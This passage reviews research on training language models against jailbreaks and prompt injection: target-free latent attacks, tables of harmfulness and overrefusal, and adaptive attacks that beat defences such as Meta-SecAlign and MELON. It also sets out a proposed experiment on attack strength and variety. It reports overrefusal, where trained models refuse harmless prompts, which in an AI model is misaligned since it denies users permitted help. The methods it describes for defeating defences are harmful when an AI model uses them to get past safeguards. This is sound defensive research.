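Latent attacks usually push the model towards one harmful answer per prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this shows the model too few ways to fail. Their attack has no target answer. They add each of 64 directions separately to the activations at layer 10 and average the resulting shift at layer 20 over several harmful prompts. They choose the directions that maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these average shifts. The nuclear norm, $\lVert C\rVert_*$, is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

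Suppose two directions each cause a shift of length 1. The nuclear norm is 1.41 if the shifts are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Doubling both shifts doubles the norm. The attack therefore searches for directions that change the model's behaviour strongly and in different ways. For example, one direction may lead to role-play and another to an answer in code. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests under every direction and to answer harmless ones as before.

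The table gives average harmfulness scores for Qwen2.5 7B on a scale from 0 to 100, together with overrefusal on OR-Bench.

| Training | GCG | TAP | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.5 |

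The code scores are the most interesting because the older methods gave little protection there on any of the three models tested. DAT also did barely better than LAT on translated requests, even though weakness on those requests was part of the motivation for DAT. The target-free method still more than doubled Qwen's overrefusal, even though its training data included other harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which makes the test easier.

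Chen and colleagues offer an experiment as evidence that variety itself protects the model. Training on the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions protected it as well as training on all 512. This shows that 64 directions are enough, but not that they have to be dissimilar. A random 64 might have done as well, because in a separate test 64 directions already gave most of the benefit.

Their tests of attack strength are more informative. Raising the strength from 5 to 15 made the attacks more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became more robust. Above 15, the attacks became still more varied but less harmful, and the extra variety didn't make up for the lost harmfulness. The trained model became slightly less robust and refused more harmless prompts.

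### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test replays attacks prepared earlier. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can make a weak defence look almost perfect. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing the method that seemed most likely to work against each. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to resist prewritten injections, succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time in the new tests.

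Testing a defence on a fixed set of attacks shows how it handles methods its developers could have known about. Many defences are trained on similar attacks, so they may learn to recognise those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. A real attacker isn't limited to the set and will look for whatever still works.

Automated searches can also miss weaknesses. On one group of defences and tasks, a search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. Against MELON, which runs an agent twice to detect injections, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information.

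A hard test of unseen attacks would therefore use a method absent from training, revise its attacks against the finished model, and give the attacker a large budget and full knowledge of the defence. None of the training methods above has clearly passed such a test. PIPETTE comes closest, since TAP and the genetic search were new to the defender and revised their injections against it. But the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model with no instructions specific to PIPETTE, and no human attackers took part.

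The genetic search follows the one that Nasr and colleagues used, but it was much weaker on Llama. It beat an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model 12.5% of the time and the undefended model only 17.5% of the time, so the Llama results reveal little about any defence. PIPETTE's results on GPT-OSS-20B and the larger Qwen model are better evidence, because the same search usually beat the original versions of those models.

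DAT and MixAT pass an easier version of the test. Both were tested against GCG and PAIR, which search for weaknesses in the model under attack, but neither was tested against a search redesigned to defeat it. MixAT was also trained on rewritten prompts, so PAIR is a weaker test of how it handles unseen kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues describe generating a response to each attack prompt, which suggests that the set of prompts was fixed, so the target-free results probably come from a static test. GPT-5.6 did well on held-out datasets, but the attacks came from GPT-Red, the attacker used in its training.

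Nasr and colleagues conclude that training gives meaningful robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model changes, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. MixAT's experiment with pregenerated attacks supports the need for new attacks. PIPETTE partly challenges that need, because it collects all its injections from the original model before the defender's training starts. An attack designed specifically against PIPETTE would show whether a wide enough range of strategies can replace new attacks during training.

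### Separating strength from variety

A sceptic could argue that the benefit attributed to variety actually comes from strength, because a stronger search tries more things and so finds more strategies. PIPETTE's attacker was the most successful of the three on both models, and the target-free attack maximises strength and variety together.

In the Qwen3 results, PISmith and PIPETTE beat almost the same share of pairs in training (68.75% and 70.54%), but the highest attack success rates against their RL defenders were 47.5% and 20%, respectively. Attack variety is a plausible reason for the gap. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which trains models on combinations of basic attack skills, is consistent with this. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues report that covering more of these skills, and not just adding data, is key to resisting new attacks.

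But the share of pairs beaten measures only how widely the attacker succeeds. It doesn't capture how strong each injection is, because an injection that works once in ten tries counts the same as one that works every time. DAT's filtering experiment shows that the effectiveness of individual attacks also matters.

A better experiment would start with a large pool of successful attacks. Researchers would run each attack many times against the original model to measure its strength, and people would label its strategy, so that the result doesn't depend on the scoring model that guided the attacker. They would then build four training sets:

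| | Few strategies | Many strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker attacks** | Succeed 10% to 30% of the time, two strategies | Succeed 10% to 30% of the time, ten strategies |
| **Stronger attacks** | Succeed 70% to 90% of the time, two strategies | Succeed 70% to 90% of the time, ten strategies |

Each set should contain the same number of attacks, spread over the same tasks and mixed with the same harmless examples. The spread of success rates should also match within each row, or the set with many strategies could happen to contain stronger attacks. The researchers should repeat the sets with few strategies using different pairs, because one pair might happen to resemble the test attacks.

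The test attacks should use strategies missing from all four sets, and an attacker should revise them against each finished model. Around 300 test cases per model would fairly reliably detect a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%, which 40 cases can't do. The researchers should also measure overrefusal, since training on stronger attacks may only make the model refuse more.

If variety matters more than strength, training on weaker attacks that use many strategies should protect better than training on stronger attacks that use few. If variety helps only among the stronger attacks, a trainer needs both strength and variety, and rewarding novelty before the attacks work would waste compute.
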